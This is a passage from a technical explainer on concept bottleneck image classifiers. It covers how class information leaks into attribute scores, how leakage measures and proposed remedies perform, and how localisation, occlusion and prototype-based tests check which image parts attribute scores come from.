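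A leaky first score could instead be 0.9 when the first attribute is present, 0.3 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounded at 0.5, this score always identifies the first attribute correctly. But it also determines the class, since y is "no" when the score is 0.1 and "yes" when it is 0.3 or 0.9. CTL for the first attribute is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the second score is exactly 0 or 1, its CTL is 0, and the model's average CTL is 0.31.

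The leaky score also carries information about the second attribute, though the two attributes are independent. The first attribute is absent half the time, and the leaky score then determines the second attribute exactly, so it provides 0.5 bits on average. The leaky score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the second attribute's score has 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5 / √1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Real scores are continuous, so the quantities cannot be found by counting cases as in this example. Parisini and colleagues estimate them from how closely the scores of different pictures cluster. Because estimates vary, they propose a cautious rule for comparing two models. They count one model as leaking more if both measures are clearly higher for it, or if one is clearly higher and the other shows no clear difference. If each model is clearly higher on one measure, the rule does not rank them.

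### Whether the measures predict interventions

If a label predictor relies on a code hidden in the attribute scores, replacing the scores with true values destroys the code. Parisini and colleagues use this to check their measures. They take the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true attribute values and subtract the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives all the true values. A result of 0 means the model can use corrections as well as possible. A large positive result means its label predictor depended on something other than the true attribute values.

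A model can have this problem even when its attribute and class accuracy are perfect. Two models achieved perfect accuracy on both measures on computer-generated shapes and differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first scored 0 on the intervention test. The second scored 0.67, meaning that its accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of the reference once it received the true attribute values. Those corrections replaced the graded scores with exact ones without changing any yes-or-no answers.

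The team then trained more models on eight datasets, varying the weight on the attributes, and calculated the correlation between each leakage measure and the intervention score. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation. The last column shows an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which uses small networks trained to predict each attribute from every other attribute's score.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
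|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial datasets (lowest to highest) | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL was the most reliable predictor, with a statistically significant correlation on all eight datasets. On the two sets of real photographs, its correlations of 0.72 and 0.49 account for about half and a quarter of the variation between models, so a reviewer could use CTL to choose between training settings but not to forecast the effect of one correction. Response to interventions is also an imperfect benchmark, because Parisini and colleagues say that a bad response always indicates leakage but a good one doesn't rule it out.

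The Oracle Impurity Score also has practical drawbacks. With 112 attributes it needs 112 × 111 = 12,432 small networks, its value changes from run to run, and it stays well above 0 even for models with hard scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports more favourable results, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between the score and the amount of hidden information across several types of model. These results aren't directly comparable with the less favourable one, which concerns the response to corrections within a family of similar models. The correlations concern the ranking of very different designs, where gaps are larger and easier to detect.

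CTL and ICL can also miss class information, because they examine attributes singly or in pairs. Suppose two scores each carry a small random-looking offset, and the class depends on whether the offsets match. Neither offset alone predicts the class or the other offset, so both measures stay at 0. A label predictor with a hidden layer could still use the combination. A probe that receives all the scores together would detect it, if the probe can also learn such combinations.

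### Smaller patches and less class information

A probe can measure how much class information the scores contain, but it can't show how that information got there. Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source by changing one part of the model at a time on CUB. In most versions, they trained the network only to predict attributes from the species labels, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

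The most informative change was to the size of the image patch that each feature could depend on. In ResNet50, a standard image network, each feature can depend on most or all of the photograph. BagNet is a related network that limits each feature to a small square patch, 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the attribute and uses the highest match as the score.

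| Network | Training | Attributes right | Species from graded scores | Species from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Attributes only | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Attributes only | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Attributes only | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Attributes only | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Attributes and species together | 70.6% | 55.0% | 55.3% |

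With 33-pixel patches, the scores predicted species with 43% accuracy, close to the 37.5% achieved with the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside such a patch. The ResNet50 model was trained only to predict one fixed row of attributes per species, not the species itself, so species can be identified from its scores without joint training.

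Some of the drop from 72% to 43% may reflect a loss of legitimate information. Attribute accuracy also fell, and Saralajew and colleagues note that a very small patch can miss a shape, a pattern or a combination of colours on several parts of the bird. The 9-pixel result is especially hard to interpret because that model matched only 76.2% of the labels, while always answering "no" would match about 80%. A probe can recover little about the species from the model's scores partly because they predict the attributes poorly.

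In the last row, by contrast, the 33-pixel model also trained on the species. The probe's accuracy at identifying species rose from 43% to 55%, while attribute accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. If better attribute detection had caused the rise, attribute accuracy should have risen too. The probe did just as well with rounded scores, so much of the species information lay in which attributes the model reported, which Havasi and colleagues' remedy can't address.

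Results also varied between training runs, by about 4 points for the joint model's species accuracy and 3 for its attribute accuracy, but this is small compared with the changes of 12 and 20 points. A more serious limitation of the design is that the team did not test every combination of settings, and replacing ResNet50 with BagNet may change more than the patch size. They therefore describe the results as evidence of how class information can enter the scores, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

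### The length of a feature vector

Another route for class information lies in how many models compute a score. They multiply a feature vector g by a weight vector wᵢ for each attribute, and the product has three factors:

sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θᵢ.

The angle θᵢ measures how well the features match attribute i. The length ‖g‖ multiplies the scores of all attributes and is not specific to any of them.

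Suppose photographs of a grosbeak and a bunting match "cone-shaped beak" equally well, with cos θ = 0.2, and the weight vector has length 1. If the grosbeak's feature vector has length 14 and the bunting's has length 10, the raw scores are 2.8 and 2.0, which become 0.94 and 0.88 when converted to values between 0 and 1. The label predictor therefore receives different numbers for the same match, and can use them to distinguish the two species if grosbeaks usually produce longer vectors.

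Saralajew and colleagues found that, in a standard concept bottleneck model, longer feature vectors tended to produce more attribute scores near their maximum (correlation 0.575). When they scaled all vectors to the same length, this effect disappeared, but species accuracy collapsed. They take this as evidence that length carried class information. It is weaker evidence than the patch experiment, because rescaling can also make a network harder to train.

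All the models in the patch experiment use vectors of length 1, so the table doesn't show the effect of length. They also compute separate features for each attribute. With shared features of length 1, a vector at one place in the image can closely match both "brown wing" and "striped wing" only if the model represents the two attributes almost identically. In the 33-pixel model, sharing the features reduced attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 77.2%, and the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 21%. Models with fixed-length vectors therefore need separate features for each attribute to produce usable scores.

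### Why random words can work as attributes

The invented attributes "blick" and "dorp" let a label predictor recover a feature exactly. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, examine how far this extends in models that use CLIP's text vectors as attribute vectors. An image has a feature vector z with d numbers, and each attribute score is the product of z with one attribute vector. If C is the matrix with one attribute vector per row, the scores are

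s = C z.

A linear classifier that works directly on the features gives a class the total w · z. A label predictor that receives only s can produce the same total with weights v if

Cᵀ v = w.

This equation has a solution for every w when there are d linearly independent attribute vectors, and d random vectors almost always are. This is why Srivastava and colleagues' error bound falls to 0 at d attributes. According to Wang and Paschke's proposition, classes that are linearly separable in the features very probably remain so once the number of random attributes is on the order of d.

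The proposed remedy is a tree of smaller bottlenecks. For everyday objects, the first branching point might separate animals from vehicles and a later one might separate cats from dogs, each with its own attributes. Random attributes at one branching point don't help at another, so a tree with m branching points needs about m × d random attributes to keep all classes separable.

Wang and Paschke tested both designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes. The features had 512 numbers, and the attributes were phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. The tree's four branching points shared the phrases among them.

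| Number of random phrases | Accuracy, single bottleneck | Accuracy, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

A linear classifier on the features themselves reached 94.6%. The single bottleneck came within five points of that with 64 phrases, an eighth of the number in the proposition. Reconstruction doesn't need to be perfect if the ten classes are already far apart in CLIP's feature space, because even a rough projection keeps them separate.

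Meaningful phrases have a larger advantage over random ones on harder tasks. The next table compares random phrases with attributes from LaBo, which selects phrases from a language model. Every design used 60 attributes on CIFAR-10 and two per class on the other datasets.

| Collection | Single bottleneck: random | Single bottleneck: real | Tree: random | Tree: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
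| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |

On Tiny ImageNet, replacing real attributes with random phrases lowered the single bottleneck's accuracy by only 1.1 points, so an accuracy of 69.9% there is almost no evidence that the attribute names mattered. On birds, the drop was 13 points, but random phrases still accounted for most of the accuracy.

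The tree makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of words, mainly because each decision uses fewer attributes. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random phrases as the single bottleneck had in total, the two designs performed about equally well. The tree also prevents some absurd explanations. In one example, the single bottleneck used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat, while the tree had assigned such phrases to vehicles. But when the tree correctly recognised a picture of bowling, one of its strongest attributes was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. A large drop in accuracy with random words therefore shows that the real words are useful as a set, though some of them may be wrong.

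### Two linear steps

Tapli and colleagues found the same weakness in models that compute both the attribute scores and the class scores with linear steps. Training one step before the other doesn't remove the weakness. The attributes limit the model's predictions only if there are too few of them, or if a sparsity penalty forces the label predictor to ignore most of them.

The experiments used ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and Places365, a collection of scene images. On both, replacing GPT-3's attributes with random strings made a negligible difference to models with two linear steps.

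Their repair computes the scores with two layers and a ReLU between them, which turns negative numbers into 0. With this change, the model's accuracy fell by the 25 points already mentioned when it used irrelevant words, and it also varied more over ten training runs.

Tapli and colleagues claim that this change forces predictions to pass through the attributes, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a large enough network with a ReLU can still compute a linear step. The repair makes training less likely to produce such a solution but doesn't rule it out. The repaired models were about 82% to 85% accurate with relevant words, so after a fall of 25 points they would still be right on more than half of the pictures, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Their scores are also still graded, and graded scores can encode class information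 whether or not the step before them is linear.

To compensate for lost accuracy, the method also trains the label predictor partly to imitate a "teacher", a linear classifier that works directly on the features. On ImageNet100, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. The teacher doesn't change the attribute scores, which the model has already learned. But the label predictor learns to use anything in the scores that helps it reproduce decisions made without attributes, and that could include leaked information.

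Tapli and colleagues also offer a check a designer can run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 phrases that match best, turns their scores into proportions pⱼ that sum to 1, and calculates the entropy −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. A low value means a few phrases stand out. The maximum, when all 100 match equally, is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On ImageNet100, relevant attributes scored 3.66, phrases about Roman law 4.50, and random strings 4.57. On CUB, the human attributes scored 4.31, not far from the 4.49 for phrases about Roman law. The check can expose an absurd list, but it seems much less able to judge a list of fine details. It also doesn't test whether a phrase that stands out is true of the image.

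### Penalising everything except the attribute

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the usual attribute loss doesn't penalise extra information in an attribute's internal value zⱼ. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the entire image and still satisfy that loss.

The paper's remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds the missing condition. It requires that someone who knows the attribute should also be able to predict zⱼ. In information theory, this means reducing I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the internal value still carries about the image X once the attribute Cⱼ is known. For yes-or-no attributes, the condition becomes a simple penalty. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

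class loss + β × attribute loss + γ × Σⱼ (μⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where μⱼ is the value that the network computes for attribute j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. The weights β and γ set the strength of the two extra terms. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each μⱼ, and the label predictor receives the noisy value zⱼ.

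The penalty acts directly on the blue-belly code. If the network computes 3.4 for grosbeaks and 2.6 for buntings, each value is 0.4 from its target and incurs a penalty of γ × 0.16. The noise also makes the gap hard to use, since a label predictor could tell the two species apart from one noisy value only about 66% of the time. But if all 112 attributes had the same small gap, their noise would largely average out and the label predictor could separate the species almost perfectly. A weak penalty can therefore leave a code spread over many attributes, with a small gap in each.

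To measure what remained, the paper withheld some attributes from each model and tested whether a separate classifier could recover them from the model's internal values. The paper counted only information that the listed attributes didn't already provide. In the table, "hidden information" is the percentage of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the internal values removed. The strict model uses the highest γ. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robotic arm, taken under controlled conditions.

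| Collection | Hidden information: ordinary CBM | Hidden information: strict model | Class right: ordinary CBM | Class right: strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of leakage in this literature. The task was to name an object's shape, which the listed attributes predicted only weakly. The ordinary model got every attribute and almost every shape right, so its display would have looked correct. Once the penalty removed the hidden information, shape accuracy fell to about what was possible from the attributes alone.

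The penalty was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the hidden information remained. On CUB, the reduction from 3.8% to 2.4% is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper acknowledges that complete removal is difficult on varied images. The penalty lowered attribute accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

The remedy also helps with corrections, because it sets "present" to 3 and "absent" to −3, replacing the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many attributes could increase the ordinary model's errors, but the minimal models kept improving, most steeply with a strong penalty. On the animal photographs, where all models had little hidden information, corrections affected them almost identically.

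Even with the new penalty, whether a score of "yes" measures the attribute depends on the labels. The experiment appears to have used species labels, given its 96% attribute accuracy on CUB. A network could then still recognise the species and output exactly 3 or −3 for each attribute to match that species' labels. The penalty would be 0. Parisini and colleagues' two measures would also be 0, because the scores would contain exactly as much information as the labels.

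This may also explain why the hidden information on CUB was so low, even in an ordinary network without attributes, which scored the same 3.8%. Once the listed attributes have nearly identified the species, that species' row of labels also determines the withheld attributes, so the internal values can add little. Labels for each photograph would make the penalty more useful, because they can differ between birds of one species. Even then, the penalty would compare each value with a label, not with the part of the bird that the label describes.

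## Which part of the image an attribute score comes from

An attribute score that always matches its label can still come from the wrong part of the bird. In the earlier example, a network computed the score for "rusty wing bars" from the grosbeak's head. Researchers use two tests to detect this. A localisation test finds where in the image the evidence for an attribute is strongest and checks whether that point lies on the part named in the attribute. An occlusion test covers that part and checks whether the score falls.

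### Heat maps and covered parts

A localisation test needs a map of where the score came from. Most image networks compute a feature vector for each cell of a grid over the picture. A standard concept bottleneck model averages these vectors over the grid and multiplies the average by the attribute's weights. With N cells, a feature vector gₖ for cell k and weights wᵢ for attribute i, the score is

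sᵢ = wᵢ · (1/N) Σₖ gₖ = Σₖ (wᵢ · gₖ) / N.

Each cell therefore contributes separately to the score. For this simple design, the common heat-map method Grad-CAM colours each area of the photograph by its cell's contribution and leaves out negative values. In more complicated networks, Grad-CAM estimates the contributions from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature would change the score.

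Even when the contributions add up exactly, the heat map is weak evidence of where a score comes from, because a cell's features in a deep network also depend on pixels outside that cell. Suppose the network detects the grosbeak's head and carries that information into the cell over the wing. The heat map then peaks on the wing, and a reviewer would think the score came from the wing bars, though the wing's pixels had no influence on it.

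An occlusion test changes the image's pixels, so it doesn't depend on a saliency map. But covering any large area can disturb a network, so the tester should also cover an unrelated part for comparison. The type of covering can also affect the result, since a black patch could itself raise the score for "black wing", and blurring may leave a wing's colour intact. The test can also miss evidence that the network used. If either the wing or the head is enough for a high score, covering the wing leaves the score high. A steady score therefore shows that the network didn't need the covered part, but the network may still have used it.

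### Testing published models

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) begins with a photograph of a bird. A standard model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but the heat map peaked on the bird's underside. When the researchers removed the head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

They then tested localisation on the CUB attributes that belong to body parts. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a heat map for each attribute and centred a 90-by-90-pixel box on the map's highest point. They counted a success if the box contained the part that CUB's workers had marked. The table gives the success rates for four kinds of model, each built on eight image networks. Five of the networks were convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring areas, and three were transformers, in which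 distant areas can exchange information directly.

| Model | Peak on the right part: convolutional networks | Peak on the right part: transformers | Species accuracy, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% | 77.2–81.5% |
| The same with yes-or-no scores | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% | 76.9–82.0% |
| Label-free model | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% | 77.6–81.2% |
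| Post-hoc model | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% | 77.3–82.2% |

If the crops were 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, the box would cover about 16% of each crop. The standard model's results with transformers would then be no better than placing the box at random. High species accuracy did not ensure good localisation, since the standard model with the highest accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest localisation result, 11.7%.

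Like all results based on heat maps, these figures would have been different with another mapping method. Huang and colleagues used a variant called Grad-CAM++ because it gave the earlier models their best results. Grad-CAM++ may suit transformers poorly, which could explain some of their low results.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of test to the same models. They marked the parts in a sample of images and used the language model GPT-4o to decide which attributes were present. In the localisation test, they checked whether the brightest area of a heat map contained the marked part. In the occlusion test, which they call deletion, they set every pixel in a box around the part to 0 and measured how much of the score remained.

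Their own model, LCBM, uses CLIP to estimate which patches match each attribute, then trains the attribute scores to depend on those patches. The table compares it with two earlier models that also need no human attribute labels. For skin disease, the marked "part" is the lesion.

| Model | Birds (CUB): part in bright area / score left | Animals (ImageNet): part in bright area / score left | Skin disease: lesion in bright area / score left |
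|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 65% / 87% | 57% / 94% | 87% / 81% |
| VLG-CBM | 54% / 90% | 55% / 99% | 65% / 89% |
| LCBM | 72% / 79% | 82% / 88% | 85% / 66% |

On birds, the bright area of the label-free model's heat maps contained the right part about two times in three, but deleting the part left 87% of the score. On skin disease, which model does better depends on the test. The label-free model's bright area contained the lesion slightly more often than LCBM's, but its scores fell much less when the lesion was deleted.

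VLG-CBM had the weakest results on both tests, although it learns from boxes that an object detector draws around parts. Training with boxes evidently doesn't ensure that the model uses those parts in a new photograph.

LCBM did better, but its scores on birds kept 79% of their value after a black box covered the relevant part. The average drop was 0.18, which together with this ratio suggests that a typical score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68. A reviewer who reads anything above 0.5 as "present" would still conclude that the bird had the attribute. Jeon and colleagues did not report the effect of covering an unrelated area, so the black box itself may have caused some of this drop.

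A localisation success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the test. The label-free model scored 65% in the later test, but Huang and colleagues reported 12% to 32% for the same method. Their box had a fixed size, whereas the bright area in the later test could be larger. The two tests also used different attributes and images.

### Covering the wrong part as a comparison

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribute scores depend on the relevant part of the image. They blacked out the area around a bird's body part, using a radius of up to 30% of the image width but leaving pixels that were closer to another part. They then compared the average change in the scores for that part's attributes with the change for other parts' attributes. If the scores are well grounded, they should change much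 more when the relevant area is missing. The same test was run on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with objects such as bowls and spoons as the attributes.

| Model | CUB: relevant area / unrelated area | COCO: relevant area / unrelated area |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Label-free model | 0.053 / 0.052 | |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
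| Probabilistic model | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On birds, the scores changed by almost the same amount whichever part was missing. The absolute changes are small partly because the averages include attributes that the bird lacks, whose scores cannot fall much. Comparing relevant with unrelated areas is therefore more informative. Filling the gaps with average pixel values instead of black gave a similar pattern.

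Raman and colleagues suggest that the last two models, which use richer representations of each attribute, may reduce the problem in some settings. The CUB results don't support this, because although these models' scores are steadier than the standard model's, they also stay steady when the relevant part is missing. The larger gap on COCO is more encouraging for the probabilistic model.

For tail colour and shape, the team also covered pixels that were closer to other parts and considered only predictions made with at least 75% confidence. Even large masks barely changed these predictions. The team suspects that the models predict a white tail from other features, such as chest colour, and may have learned this because some training photographs hide the tail. Species labels reinforce this, since they mark the tail as white even when it is hidden.

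A calculation by Raman and colleagues shows how accurate such guessing can be. Suppose a network knows s other attribute values that can serve as clues to tail colour. Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of images, and when it is present, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that never uses the tail can then have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the clues occur independently, the last term is the chance that no clue is present. With 20 clues, each present in 20% of images and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.06. A network could therefore get tail colour right in about 94% of photographs without using the tail.

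A score can depend on pixels outside the attribute's own area even when attributes aren't correlated. The team also drew pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position was unrelated to the shape at another. Concept bottleneck models identified every shape correctly. But the most damaging change the team found to the pixels outside a shape's own area could shift the average score by at least 0.4, and by over 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Such changes are unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so the result shows more about what could influence a score than about what usually does.

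More varied training data made an attribute's score depend less on the other attributes in ordinary images. The team compared scores for images that shared an attribute's value but differed in other attributes. When the training data contained half of the available attribute combinations, the largest differences in score averaged only 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. The differences were larger when the training data contained fewer combinations.

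Measures of leakage can't replace these tests. The Oracle Impurity Score, which measures information about one attribute in another's score, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for models that differed widely in how much the wrong pixels could change their attribute scores. It compares scores with labels and doesn't change the image.

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Averages over all attributes don't show which part of the bird a network used instead. Saralajew and colleagues could find out without a heat map because their network with 33-pixel patches, described in the discussion of leakage, takes each attribute score from a single patch whose exact location is known.

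They counted a peak as correct if the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the marked part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included an attribute only if a worker had called it at least "probably" present, the model had also predicted it, and the part was visible. That left about 68,000 image-attribute pairs for the model trained on species labels and 77,000 for the one trained on separate labels for each photograph.

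| Part that the attribute names | Peaks on the right part: species labels | Peaks on the right part: per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the network mostly used the head, whatever part the attribute named. The head is often the best clue to a bird's species, so with these labels it is also a good clue to every attribute on the species' list, including wing colour. A network that always used the head would get the head attributes right, so the high figure of 0.80 for those attributes is not strong evidence of grounding.

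The tail result supports this explanation. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so random peaks would land near the tail more often than the 1% measured in the test. The network located the bird well enough, since about 95% of its peaks were within half the image width of the correct part, but the peaks were at the wrong end of the bird.

Per-image labels made the head less useful, because two birds with similar heads could now have different labels for their wings or breasts. Peaks on the body became much more accurate, but those on tails and legs stayed inaccurate. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid and to tails and legs being small and at the edge of the bird.

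Results are less encouraging on a stricter test, which uses pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, such as "brown wing" and "brown breast". It checks whether the peak for the wing attribute is closer to the wing than to the breast, so guessing would succeed half the time. The model with species labels succeeded 51.9% of the time, and per-image labels raised this only to 56.9%. Both tests leave out attributes that the model wrongly predicted as present, where poor grounding may be more common.

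The team then tested two models trained on species labels: the small-patch model and a concept embedding model, which gives each attribute a vector of unnamed numbers in addition to a score. They blurred the part of the image that each attribute describes and, as controls, random areas and unrelated parts.

| Effect of blurring | Small-patch model (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
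|---|---|---|
| Average drop when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| How much larger than for a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| How much larger than for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |

The embedding model's scores hardly changed, and blurring an unrelated part affected them almost as much as blurring the named part. But blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A reviewer who compared the displayed scores before and after would find almost nothing to explain the new prediction. Saralajew and colleagues do not report how often the controls changed the species, so some of these changes may be a general reaction to blurring.

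The small-patch model also favors the head, although its average looks much better. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's attributes by only 0.135. Direct comparison between the two models is also unreliable because their score ranges, image networks and image crops differ, so the controls within each model are safer evidence.

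### Comparing parts with training images

Some classifiers show a reviewer both the area they used and a similar area from a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which learns from species labels alone and has no named attributes. Each of its prototypes stands for a part of an image, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow.

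ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph, 224 pixels wide, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a feature vector for each cell.
2. The model calculates the squared distance between every cell's vector z and every prototype p. It has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in all.
3. It converts each distance to a similarity, log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity to any cell.
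4. A label predictor multiplies the 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, an image's best match to a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head has a similarity of 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), while its best match to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head has a similarity of only 1.447 (a squared distance of about 0.31). Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other, and training later adjusts these weights. With the starting weights, the two prototypes together give the clay-colored sparrow 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 points and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 ≈ −0.53.

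Training first shapes the features so that each image has a cell close to one of its own species' prototypes and no cell close to any other species' prototypes. The method then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same species, so the model can display a real photograph for every prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how enlarging the 7 by 7 map of distances to the size of the image produces a heat map of the matching area.

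This explanation has an advantage over Grad-CAM because the model uses the displayed similarities to choose the species. However, a reviewer still can't tell which property made the two heads similar, such as the crown's stripes, the beak's shape or the brightness of the photograph.

### Objections to image-part prototypes

Two patches with similar features in the network may not look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues criticised prototype explanations for this reason in *This looks like that... does it?* (2021). ProtoPNet's training could cause this mismatch because it rewards the network for placing patches of the same species close together in feature space, whether or not they look alike. A patch of plain wing could end up close to a striped crown if both help to identify a clay-colored sparrow.

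The match may also come from outside the highlighted area. When the method enlarges the map, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the cell's features can depend on a much larger area. This is also true of the training image, so the model might display two birds' heads side by side when the similarity came from their wings or from the leaves behind them.

Huang and colleagues tried to answer this second objection by training the features to stay in place. Their model computes each attribute score from 2,000 prototypes similar to ProtoPNet's, and adds three penalties. The first encourages deep features to keep the pattern of similarities between areas that the early layers found. The second trains the grid of features to flip or rotate with the photograph. The third makes the maps of attributes more similar if they name the same part and less similar if they name different parts.

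On convolutional networks, prototypes alone placed the peak on the right part in 43–47% of cases, and adding the penalties raised this to 63–71%. On transformers, the rate rose from 30–35% to 42–47%. Species accuracy was about as high as in ordinary networks, and the method was trained without marked part positions.

The comparison with earlier models isn't entirely fair, because the new model's maps come from its prototypes and the others' from Grad-CAM++. For each attribute, the new map also averages only the ten most important of 2,000 prototypes. An occlusion test provides better evidence, because blacking out the named parts reduced attribute accuracy much more with the three penalties than without them. The penalties therefore seem to have changed which pixels the scores depend on.

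The penalties still don't guarantee that an attribute score comes from the part of the image its map highlights. A cell over the wing could contain information about the head and satisfy the flipping penalty perfectly, because flipping the photograph moves the head and the wing together. The third penalty acts only on the maps, so it can also make a map look right without changing where the information comes from.

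The source of an attribute score is easier to identify in a network whose features each depend on a small patch of the image. If a cell's features depend on only 33 by 33 pixels, the highlighted patch must be the source. Saralajew and colleagues chose such a network for this reason, and found that their model's score for "brown wing" often came from a patch on the head. Using small patches helped reveal this error but didn't prevent it. Small patches also don't guarantee that a person would find two patches similar. That depends on the features and has to be tested with people.

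### Example parts for named attributes

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines ProtoPNet's unnamed example parts with the attribute names of a standard concept bottleneck model, which gives no examples. Its model, PGCM, stores a table whose rows each contain a picture of an image part and a list of that part's attributes. One row might pair a picture of a red, striped wing with "red" and "striped".

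To classify a photograph, a separate network first cuts it into parts and masks everything else. The model then compares each part with the pictures in the table and divides a total weight of 1 among them according to their similarity. If qⱼ is the weight of picture j and πⱼ is the probability that the table gives for "red" in that row, the part's probability of being red is

Σⱼ qⱼ × πⱼ.

Suppose a part matches three pictures with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their probabilities for "red" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The part's score for "red" is the weighted sum, 0.63 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.65. The model rounds this to "yes" and passes only the yes-or-no answers for all parts to the label predictor.

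A reviewer can check whether each picture in the table really has the attributes in its row. If only two pictures are marked "red", the model judges whether something is red by its resemblance to either of them. The reviewer might find that one of them shows an orange beak and correct the label, or delete a picture that shows only background. A standard model has no such table, so a reviewer must work out how the network represents "red" from its behaviour on many images.

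The model recomputes each prototype's features from its picture, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the method also replaces every picture with the closest part from a real training image. Both steps make the pictures more trustworthy. For new photographs, the model masks everything outside the extracted parts, so the masked pixels can't affect its scores.

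However, the table doesn't show why a new part matched a picture. The network still calculates the similarity from its features, so the objection to ProtoPNet's similarities also applies here. Training rewards the network both for choosing pictures that resemble the part and for choosing pictures with the right attributes, so it could match two parts that a person would consider quite different. A reviewer who has approved every row still needs to check the matches on new photographs.

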